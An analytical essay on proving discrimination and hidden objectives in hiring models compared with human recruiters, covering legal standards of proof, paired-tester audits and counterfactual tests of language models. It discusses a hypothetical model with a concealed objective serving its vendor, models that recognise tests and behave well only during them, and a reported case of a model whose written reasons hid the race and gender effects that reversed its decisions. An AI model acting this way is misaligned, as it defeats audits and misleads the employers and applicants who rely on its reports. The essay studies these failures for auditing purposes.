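# Should learned models be held to a higher standard of proof than the humans they replace?

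## What must be proved, by whom and how firmly

Learned models are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written out by a programmer. They now make or shape many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whom to interview, lend to or jail before trial. The law forbids people who make such decisions to act on certain motives, and courts and economists have spent decades working out how to show that someone did. People disagree about whether those methods also work for models, and whether a model should have to pass a stricter test than the person it replaces. Hiring is the most familiar setting. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reports that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the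 federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, argues that courts' long-standing question of whether a hiring test measures what the job requires still applies to these screeners.

Suppose a company plans to replace its twenty recruiters, who read applications and decide whom to interview, with a single screening model from a vendor. Before it switches, it wants to rule out both a preference against an ethnic group and a hidden preference for applicants who benefit the vendor. For example, the vendor might also sell a career-coaching subscription, and the model might rank subscribers a little higher than their applications deserve. Discrimination law covers the ethnic preference but not the commercial one. Still, the company would fire a recruiter who took kickbacks from a coaching firm, and it has much the same reason to reject the model.

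Whether the model should face a higher standard than the recruiters did is really three questions. The first is who has to prove the claim, and therefore loses if they fail to. The second is how probable the claim must be before anyone accepts it. The third is which kinds of evidence count, whether test results, hiring statistics, the reasons the model prints beside its rankings, or measurements of its internal activity. Someone could sensibly require the vendor to prove the claim and still ask only that it be more likely than not.

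American employment law treats who must prove something and how firmly they must prove it as separate questions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the distributor had to prove that they fell under an exemption for outside salesmen. The trial court had demanded clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the employer had to meet only the ordinary standard, more likely than not. The employees had wanted a stricter standard partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court answered that employers have the same advantage in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. A vendor likewise knows far more about its model than any accuser could. On the Court's reasoning, that advantage doesn't justify a stricter standard, though it may be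 a good reason to put the burden of proof on the vendor.

### Burdens and standards

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is tied. This distinction decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, claimants seeking certain disability benefits won when the evidence on each side weighed the same. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won benefits with the help of this rule. The Court struck the rule down because federal law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for the award, so the same evenly balanced evidence would now defeat a claim.

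Silence works in the same way. On the account in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a party with the burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence at all. So if nobody tests the screening model, an accuser who carries the burden loses and the model runs; a vendor who carries it loses and the recruiters stay. (In suits over a person's motive, courts pass the duty of production back and forth in a sequence named after the *McDonnell Douglas* case, while persuasion stays with the accuser.)

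How firmly the party with the burden must persuade is the business of the standard of proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court described three:

- **Preponderance of the evidence** means more likely than not. It is the default in civil suits, and the two sides share the risk of error about equally.
- **Clear and convincing evidence** is the intermediate standard. Some courts require it for accusations of fraud, and the government must meet it before it takes away someone's citizenship.
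- **Proof beyond a reasonable doubt** is the criminal standard. Society takes nearly the whole risk of error on itself and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

Courts have not agreed on percentages for the two higher standards of proof, and the Court conceded that it knew of no direct studies of how jurors understand the differences among the standards.

*Addington* concerned a man whose mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Supreme Court required more than a preponderance of the evidence, because he stood to lose much more from a mistake than the state did. It declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, reasoning that this standard suits "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed the act. A psychiatric diagnosis is an interpretation of facts, and the state might never manage to prove one so firmly. Whether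 a model has a hidden objective looks more like a question of diagnosis than one of specific fact. If so, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt may decide the question in advance, because the available evidence might never meet that standard.

In employment discrimination cases, the standard of proof is preponderance of the evidence. An applicant who thinks that one of the twenty recruiters turned her down for her ethnicity has to show that this is more likely than not.

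### Treatment, impact and purpose

She has two kinds of claim under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that governs employment. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It requires proof of motive, but the motive need not be dislike. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that the law also forbids an employer to mark women down because sound statistics show that they leave the workforce more often.

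A plaintiff claiming disparate impact does not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. If a neutral practice, such as a running test for police recruits, harms one group more than another, the employer must have a sufficient justification for it. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, stress that showing unequal outcomes is only the first step. The employer may then justify them by the needs of the business, and the plaintiff may respond by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet those needs equally well.

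Who must prove that an employer's practice is justified has been disputed for decades. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer had only to produce evidence of a business reason. Two years later Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and under the *Title VII Statute* a party that must "demonstrate" something now has to persuade as well as produce evidence. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims survive it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But it puts the burden of proving a practice unreasonable on plaintiffs, according to another National Law Review article.

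This reflects an older disagreement about the purpose of disparate impact. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how it can be defended as a way to catch hidden bad motives or as a way to end the subordination of certain groups, whatever anyone's motive. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the first view. In a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), it says impact serves to "smoke out intentional discrimination". If that view prevails, what it takes to prove a motive will matter much more.

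The leading case on what it takes to prove intentional discrimination under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above nearly all nonveterans. Helen Feeney, a state employee, earned the second-highest score in a 1971 examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Fewer than 2 percent of the state's women were veterans, so the legislature almost certainly knew that the preference would disadvantage women.

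The Court held that a legislature's awareness that a rule will harm women does not prove a discriminatory purpose. The legislature must have chosen the rule at least in part "because of," not merely "in spite of," that harm. The Court granted that such an inevitable harm supports a strong inference of purpose, but said that "an inference is a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and found that the statute's history suggested otherwise. Justice Stevens added that the rule disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as 3 million women, which counted against a purpose of favouring men. Justice Marshall, in dissent, would have shifted the burden of proof to the state. Because the effect was so lopsided and foreseeable, he thought the state should have to establish that sex played no part in its choice.

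### What a model has in place of a motive

Applying the *Feeney* question to the screening model requires identifying what in a model could correspond to the legislature's purpose. One candidate is the developer's intent, meaning what the people at the vendor wanted. Another is the objective function, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish a "trainer", the algorithm that searches past data for the rule that best predicts some chosen outcome, such as the revenue a salesperson brings in, from a "screener", the resulting rule, which scores applicants. An investigator can look up the objective function but has no such direct access to a recruiter's motives. Partly for this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues hold that an algorithm, unlike a person, has "no ulterior motives".

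The screener may nonetheless do things that its objective function does not specify and nobody planned. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks on photographs of celebrities to predict one attribute, such as smiling, with a penalty for giving positive answers to one group (men, say) more often than to another. In 71 of 72 pairings of attributes, a simple classifier tended to identify the group more easily from the network's last internal layer as the penalty grew stronger. In one pairing it recovered gender with 98 percent accuracy. The researchers also identified individuals who would have received a positive answer had their apparent race or gender been different. The developers wanted equal rates of positive answers and the objective function rewarded them, but the networks equalized the rates by sorting people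 into groups and treating the groups differently. The experiment shows that an investigator cannot determine from the objective function what the screener learned, although detecting smiles in photographs is very different from hiring, and a network that tracks gender does not necessarily have a hidden goal.

So we need a third candidate, the *forbidden objective*, which matters most to the company. It is an end that a model's outputs systematically serve and that its users or the law have ruled out. (The counterpart in a person is a *prohibited motive*, a reason on which the law forbids that person to act.) "Systematically serve" has to separate ends from by-products, as "because of" does in *Feeney*. Suppose applicants who subscribe to the vendor's coaching tend to rank highest. Perhaps coaching teaches people to write better applications, and the vendor's gain is a by-product. That explanation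 fails if subscribers still rank higher when everything else in the applications is equal. If the vendor then replaces coaching with another product, and the rankings shift to favor people who buy that product, it becomes hard to describe the model without mentioning the vendor's benefit. The company would not want a fixed bonus for subscribers either, but such a shift is much better evidence of an objective.

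Xiang and Raji argue that intent is inherently human and that an algorithm "cannot possess intent by itself", so the concept of disparate treatment may not apply to the non-human parts of a system. This has force as a point about American legal vocabulary, and a court that wants to hold somebody liable for intentional discrimination will presumably look for a person. It is a weaker objection to the definition above, which mentions no mental state. The Court also accepted in *Feeney* that proof of purpose must usually rest on objective factors, and a legislature does not have a single mind. British law does not require intention for direct discrimination, its nearest equivalent to disparate treatment. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that the test is whether a protected characteristic was the reason for the worse treatment,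 and that no hostile motive is needed. The dispute about intent is therefore important for deciding who is liable, but has little bearing on whether the company should install the model.

### Proving presence and proving absence

A court asks the accuser to prove that a motive was present. The company wants a *certificate*, a finding made before or during use that the model lacks a named objective, so somebody has to show that the objective is absent. Justice Marshall's dissent comes close to requiring this kind of proof, but the ordinary lawsuit does not. When an applicant sues and loses, the court has found only that she failed to prove her case, and none of the twenty recruiters has ever held a certificate.

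This changes whom a higher standard protects. Suppose that, after all the evidence is in, the probability that the model favours the vendor's customers is 30 percent. An accuser loses under any of the three standards. Under a preponderance standard the model also gets its certificate, since there is a 70 percent probability that it doesn't favour them. If the standard is raised to 75 percent, the accuser still loses, but so does whoever wants the certificate. A higher standard, which protects the accused in court, therefore makes a certificate harder to get. How high to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

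Proving that a prohibited motive was absent also takes different evidence from proving that one was present. A single frank email from a recruiter can prove presence, but absence has to be inferred from many places where the motive would probably have been visible and was not.

How fast it builds up follows from a rule of probability that holds for people and models alike. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 90 percent is 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

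posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the company starts out 90 percent confident that the model has no preference for the vendor's customers. It runs a test that catches 80 percent of models with such a preference and wrongly flags 5 percent of models without one. A clean result has a probability of 95 percent if the preference is absent and 20 percent if it is present, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. It would therefore raise the odds of absence from 9:1 to 42.75:1, a probability of about 97.7 percent. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of presence (80 percent over 5 percent), so it would raise the odds of presence from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64 percent. That satisfies a preponderance standard but probably nothing stricter. The flag is much stronger evidence than the clean result, but it leaves more doubt because the company began so confident that the model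 had no preference.

Under this rule, some kinds of evidence count more than others. The vendor's assurance that its model is clean counts for little, with a likelihood ratio near 1, because a vendor would say so whether or not it was true.

Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, lowers the likelihood ratio. If half of the models that would otherwise have been caught recognise the test and behave well during it, a clean result has a probability of 60 percent even when the preference is present. The ratio then falls to about 1.6, and the company ends up 93 percent confident that the preference is absent, which is close to where it began.

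The company also can't always make up the loss by testing more. If the original test misses a bad model only by chance, a second clean result multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 203 to 1. But this multiplication is valid only if the results are independent given whether the model is bad, and a model that passed because it detected the test will very likely detect it again. The company could repeat that test many times and still be unable to distinguish such a model from a clean one.

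## Paired testers and matched applications sent to human employers

People who notice a test can also behave well until it ends, so investigators of landlords and employers have long disguised their tests as ordinary business. Their main tool is the paired test, in which two applicants match except for one protected trait, such as race. If the same landlord or employer treats the two applicants differently in enough of these tests, the trait is the likely reason.

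### Testers in person

In a housing test, a coordinator picks an advertised apartment and recruits two testers of the same sex and about the same age, for example one Black and one white. The coordinator gives them matching incomes, jobs and family circumstances to report. Each tester separately contacts the rental agent about the apartment, then writes down what the agent offered, showed and quoted, without consulting the other tester. The coordinator then compares the two accounts.

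An agent who recognized the testers could show them both every available apartment, then go back to turning Black renters away. Even if the agent doesn't recognize them, one pair doesn't prove much, because somebody may have rented the apartment between the two visits. Investigators therefore run many pairs and compare how often the white tester was treated better with how often the minority tester was.

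In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that testers who receive false information about available housing have standing, the right to bring a suit, under section 804(d) of the Fair Housing Act, as Barth (1982) summarises the ruling in *Civil Rights*. That section forbids telling anyone, because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Quimbee's case brief, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, gives the facts. A group called Housing Opportunities Made Equal sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask separately about apartments in a suburb of Richmond, Virginia. The owner told Coleman that there were no vacancies but told Willis that there were. The lie was itself the injury, so it didn't matter that Coleman had no plans to move. Willis had been told the truth and could not sue on that ground.

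The legal position is less clear for jobs. The economist David Neumark writes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that American courts let organisations file claims based on evidence from their tests. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters call the testers' legal standing unresolved. Both papers cite the same 1996 EEOC document.

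The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has run national paired-tester studies about once a decade, with results in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The fourth study, summarised in HUD's *Housing Discrimination*, consisted of more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to Dillman's *Study Finds More Subtle Housing Discrimination Persists in US* (2013). HUD's *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Face More Subtle Housing Discrimination* (2013) reports that blatant refusals had continued to decline, but that Black, Hispanic and Asian testers still heard about fewer homes than equally qualified white testers. A real homeseeker would rarely notice this, because she never finds out what the agent offered other people. HUD acknowledges that the results may understate the problem, partly because the minority testers were better qualified than actual minority homeseekers in most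 markets.

### Matched applications on paper

Live testers know what the test is for, which can affect how they behave. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that one earlier hiring study began its training with an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects to be rejected may interview a little worse, and he doesn't actually want the job. Live testers are also expensive, so studies used few pairs, and a single badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

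Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés instead of testers. They took résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online more than six months earlier, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them by quality. They then used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago résumés in Boston, substituting local schools and employers, so that the fictitious applicants would not resemble the real ones too closely. They used Massachusetts birth records to find first names far more common in one racial group than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not take them for Black names.

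For each newspaper advertisement, the researchers usually chose four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly assigned Black-sounding names to one stronger and one weaker résumé, and white-sounding names to the other two. They counted the calls and emails inviting applicants to interview. Because the same résumé had a Black-sounding name for some employers and a white-sounding name for others, a difference in callbacks over many advertisements could only come from the names.

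In 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for résumés with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for those with Black-sounding names.

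Most employers provided no evidence either way, because 83 percent of the advertisements led to no callbacks. Employers favoured the white applicants for about 8.4 percent of the advertisements and the Black applicants for about 3.5 percent. Some of those differences, in both directions, were presumably due to chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore had strong evidence of discrimination in two cities' job markets but very little about any particular employer.

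To learn about particular employers, researchers have to test each one many times. Kline and colleagues did this between 2019 and 2021 with 108 large companies, all Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries. They aimed for 125 entry-level openings at each company, each in a different county. They sent four pairs of applications to each opening, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair. To avoid detection, they left a day or two between pairs and never reused a name, phone number or email address at the same company. Where a company required a personality test, they gave random answers that would still pass.

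Across 83,643 applications, employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap is about 9 percent of the Black contact rate, compared with 50 percent in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The relative gap is smaller partly because employers contacted nearly a quarter of all applicants, which makes a difference of two or three percentage points a smaller share of the contact rate. Very large employers may also discriminate less than others.

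The companies differed a great deal. The standard deviation of the racial gap across companies was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For sex the average gap was close to zero, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation there was 2.7 points. An average of zero is thus poor evidence that nobody discriminates. (The gaps varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, which led Kline and colleagues to doubt that screening software explained the differences.)

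### From an average to a named company

Even a thousand applications to one company give a very noisy estimate of its bias. In a later study of 97 of the companies, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) found that the typical company favoured white names by about 10 percent. The typical standard error, a measure of how far chance tends to push an estimate, was also about 10 percent. Twenty-one companies appeared to favour Black names, though chance could account for all of them.

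One solution to this problem is to use data from all the companies when judging each one. In the earlier paper, Kline and colleagues calculated how surprising each company's gap would be if the company treated both sets of names alike. They also estimated how many of the companies did treat them alike. They used both results to draw up a list of discriminating companies, expecting no more than 5 percent of the entries to be mistakes. The list had 23 companies, so they expected about one error at most.

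The 5 percent limit is far stricter than "more likely than not", if one accepts the statistical model. But it applies to the whole list, and the evidence against a company near the bottom may be much weaker than the evidence against one at the top. Kline and colleagues are unsure whether such evidence alone would win a disparate treatment suit, and suggest that agencies use it to decide whom to investigate.

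The report card named the companies and graded them against one another. Its rule for ranking one company below another is a small bet, in which a correct ranking earns a quarter of a point, a wrong one loses a full point, and a tie scores nothing. If *p* is the probability that the ranking is correct, the bet is worth making when

0.25 × *p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.8.

The 80 percent threshold follows from treating a wrong ranking as four times as bad as a right one is good. Someone who thought a false accusation was worse than that would set a higher threshold. Applied to all 97 companies at once, the rule sorted them into three grades, with an expected 3.9 percent of all pairs of companies in the wrong order. The expected error rate is higher for pairs in neighbouring grades, at 11 to 14 percent.

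Two companies, the car retailer AutoNation and the Napa chain's owner, Genuine Parts, got the worst grade. On average they contacted white applicants about 24 percent more often than Black ones, compared with 3 percent for companies with the best grade. A Genuine Parts executive told Michigan Public (2024) that the company was always evaluating its practices, and AutoNation did not reply. Kline and colleagues state that their estimates are not an assessment of whether any company broke the law.

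When Kline and colleagues added information about each company's industry, the number of companies with the worst grade rose from two to nine, including Disney. Disney's own results slightly favoured Black names, with a wide margin of error, but most of its jobs in the sample were in its shops, and other retailers in its category had done badly. Kline and colleagues grant that the method improves the grades on average but may misjudge a company that is untypical of its industry. It is also uncomfortably close to judging an applicant by the record of her group, which the law forbids employers to do. The method seems reasonable enough for deciding whom to investigate, but it would be weak proof against Disney.

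### Equal averages, unequal spreads

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a test with perfectly matched written applications can show discrimination where there is none. Neumark explains their argument and a partial solution.

A résumé shows only part of an applicant's quality, and the employer has to guess at the rest. Suppose this hidden part averages zero in both group A and group B, but has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. Suppose also that the matched résumés leave every applicant one unit short of the employer's bar, so an applicant passes only if the hidden part is greater than 1. If the hidden part follows a bell curve, that threshold is one standard deviation above the average for group A and half a standard deviation above it for group B. About 16 percent of group A and 31 percent of group B then pass, even though the employer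 uses the same bar for everyone.

The result reverses with stronger résumés. If the researchers put every applicant one unit above the employer's bar, 84 percent of group A pass, compared with 69 percent of group B. The direction of the error therefore depends on how good the invented applicants look relative to that bar, which researchers usually don't know.

Paired tests can also miss real discrimination. If the employer in the weaker-résumé example marks every member of group B down by one unit, group B applicants need a hidden quality of 2 to pass. That is one standard deviation above their group's average, so 16 percent pass, the same share as in group A, and a paired test would show equal treatment.

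Neumark's correction uses résumés of different quality. If a credential worth half a unit is added to everyone's résumé, group A's distance to the bar shrinks by half a standard deviation, but group B's shrinks by only a quarter, because group B's standard deviation is 2 units and group A's is 1. A researcher who sees that the credential moves group A twice as far can infer that group B's standard deviation is twice as large, and then convert group B's distance from the bar back into units. If that distance is half a standard deviation, it equals one unit, the same as for group A, and there is no discrimination. If it is a full standard deviation, it equals two units, and the extra unit is the employer's penalty.

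Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés for other reasons, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. In his main estimates, the qualifications that the résumés did not show varied 15 to 37 percent more among Black applicants than among white applicants, although he could not rule out equal variation. The racial penalty itself lowered the callback rate for Black applicants by 5 to 9 percentage points, while the wider variation raised it by 3 to 6. On these figures, the original gap of about 3 points understated the discrimination.

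Neumark's method assumes that employers value a credential equally whichever group the applicant belongs to. Researchers can partly check this when résumés vary in several ways. If the assumption holds, each credential's effect should be smaller by the same proportion in the group with the wider spread. Neumark's data passed this check. But Bertrand and Mullainathan had suggested another reason why credentials did so little for Black applicants, which could also produce data that pass. Employers with many résumés to read may stop reading one when they see a Black name, which would weaken the effect of every credential on it. When Neumark simulated data that violated the assumption, his method misestimated the amount of discrimination, but it did not find discrimination where there was none or get its direction wrong.

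The objection may not help an employer in court, because an employer who calls back fewer members of one group on the belief that their hidden qualities vary less is still deciding by group. Neumark writes that, as far as he knows, legal scholars don't treat assumptions about variance as discriminatory, but Kline and colleagues count any decision influenced by an applicant's perceived race as disparate treatment. Their reading fits better with the rule that employers may not act on statistics about women, even accurate ones. The objection is stronger as a warning about prediction, because a gap that depends on which résumés the researchers wrote may not appear among real applicants.

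### What a paired test proves

When a well-run paired test finds a gap, it proves that the trait, or whatever signalled it, changed the result at one stage for applicants of the kind tested. In written applications the signal is nearly always a name, and employers might take a name like Latoya as a sign of a poor family. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using birth records that gave the mother's education. Among names of the same race and sex, those with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks, and if anything they got fewer. This check is rough because each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés and each female name on about 200. The much larger experiment by Kline and colleagues also found no clear differences among first names of the same race and sex, so class probably explains little of the gap.

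The test can't distinguish an employer's dislike of Black applicants from a belief that they will be less productive, though either would be disparate treatment. A bigger limitation is that it doesn't measure what happens after the first callback. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not say who would have got the job or at what wage, and an employer who invites both applicants may still reject one at the interview for her race. For this reason, Kline and colleagues say that a company could cite a clean result in answer to a charge of discrimination but would probably need further evidence.

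The test also doesn't identify who made the decision. Kline and colleagues estimate that at least a fifth of the openings at the 23 companies on their list discriminated against Black names, but they can't tell which ones. Suppose one of the twenty recruiters calls back 25 percent of white applicants and 23 percent of equally good Black ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an investigator would need about 7,000 applications from each group, assuming each decision is independent of the others. Even a gap as large as the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found would take about 1,100 from each. The recruiter would very likely notice so many extra applications, and the investigator would still have nineteen more recruiters to test. The company could put the same applications through a screening model in a day.

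## The same application with one fact changed, given to a model

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant, and an investigator wants to know whether he would have invited her to an interview if she had been white. The investigator can ask him, but he may lie or not know. Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet persistently denied that the others had influenced them. With a model, the investigator can change the name on the application, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This matched-input test is a large part of why Kleinberg and colleagues think discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm decides.

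### Inspecting the trainer, questioning the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to understand the model's code. They concede that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do without running it. But an investigator can examine what the developers fed into the algorithm and experiment with its outputs.

On their account, the trainer produces the screener mechanically, so a disparity that doesn't reflect real differences between groups must come from choices people made in setting up the trainer. One choice is the outcome to predict. A police department that trains on arrests will rank recruits differently from one that trains on rapport with the community, and a firm that trains on its managers' past hiring decisions will reproduce the managers' biases. Another choice is the inputs. An employer might look up the rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year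 colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. The third choice is the training data. In an extreme case, a firm could hire its least productive minority applicants for a while to give the whole group a bad record.

An outsider who has the records of these choices can repeat the training. If the new screener is markedly more accurate than the original, someone may have tampered with the original. This works only if firms store the data, the trainer and the screener and make them available for inspection. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require that. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

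Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that nothing further can go wrong inside the screener, because an algorithm has no ulterior motives. That is reasonable for a program that predicts sales from a spreadsheet of past employees, but less so for a language model. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model can rate applicants without being trained on ratings of applicants. Its developer trains it on an immense body of general text, and the employer only describes the job. Nobody at the employer chose an outcome to predict, such as future sales, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training. The investigator therefore has to rely mainly on the "what if" question, and more heavily than Kleinberg and colleagues intended.

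### Early tests that disagreed

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. The models rated each version from 1 to 5. In general, they rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

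In the same year, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the reverse in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, and ranked résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of cases and female-associated names in only 11.1 percent. Black men were disadvantaged in up to 100 percent of cases. These figures measure how often a group was favoured or disadvantaged, not by how much. Both studies are out of date as descriptions of what employers use, but they were an early sign that a result for one model, used in one way, is weak evidence about another.

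### Adding a company to the prompt

Earlier researchers had found that they could reduce such gaps by telling the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked under conditions closer to real hiring. They gave models the résumés of information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns, and included one of four instructions against bias. With nothing else in the prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates between Black and white applicants to about 2 percentage points or less.

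They then added the sort of material that an employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, copied from Meta's careers page. One model, Mistral Small, went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less. (The direction makes no difference to a claim of disparate treatment, since Title VII protects white and male applicants too.)

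Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the models had to write a short piece of reasoning before they answered, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The language about diversity on Meta's page did not seem to explain the gaps, which remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

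Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o read it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at greater length, in a setting where it invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the applicant's identity reversed the decision, and none of the reasoning acknowledged this. One was for a military computer specialist. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, it counted the same background against him and rejected him. Either explanation would look sensible on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to see the problem.

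Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the models. As a language model processes a text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran two sets of texts through each model, one with white-associated and one with Black-associated details, and averaged the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that tracks race. They then adjusted the activations for every new application:

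new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The midpoint here is halfway between the two groups' average positions. The adjustment gives every application the same position along the race direction, whatever race it suggested, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

After the edit, the gaps fell to less than 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a standard test of general knowledge. In the realistic setting, one model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent. Closing the gaps alone probably would not raise it that much, so the edit seems to have changed something besides the treatment of race and gender.

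In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap too, although its race direction came from other texts that signalled race differently. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not to some other feature of the colleges. Nobody can run this experiment on a recruiter, because nobody can switch off a recruiter's perception of race and leave the application unchanged. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only models that anyone can download, not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

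### Newer models and other decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger test based on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and asked fourteen models, released between 2023 and April 2026, whether to advance each applicant to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues had found among large employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that it happened because developers adjusted their models' behaviour after initial training. But they tested only one model from 2023, and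 its result may not be typical of the older generation.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models from this year, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models rated applications, answered yes or no, and ranked applicants against one another. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a gap after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was just under half a point. To check that the ranking test could detect disparities, the researchers planted some in the medical rankings. They recovered the largest almost in full but could not distinguish the smallest from zero.

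These results make the newest models look fairly even-handed about whom to invite, but a model can treat two groups alike at that stage and differently at the next. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1 to 3 percent. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, advanced women 1.85 points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' tests, but estimated men's salaries $899 higher when Keita and colleagues had it act as a recruiter. An employer who tested only the invitations would have concluded that the model favoured women.

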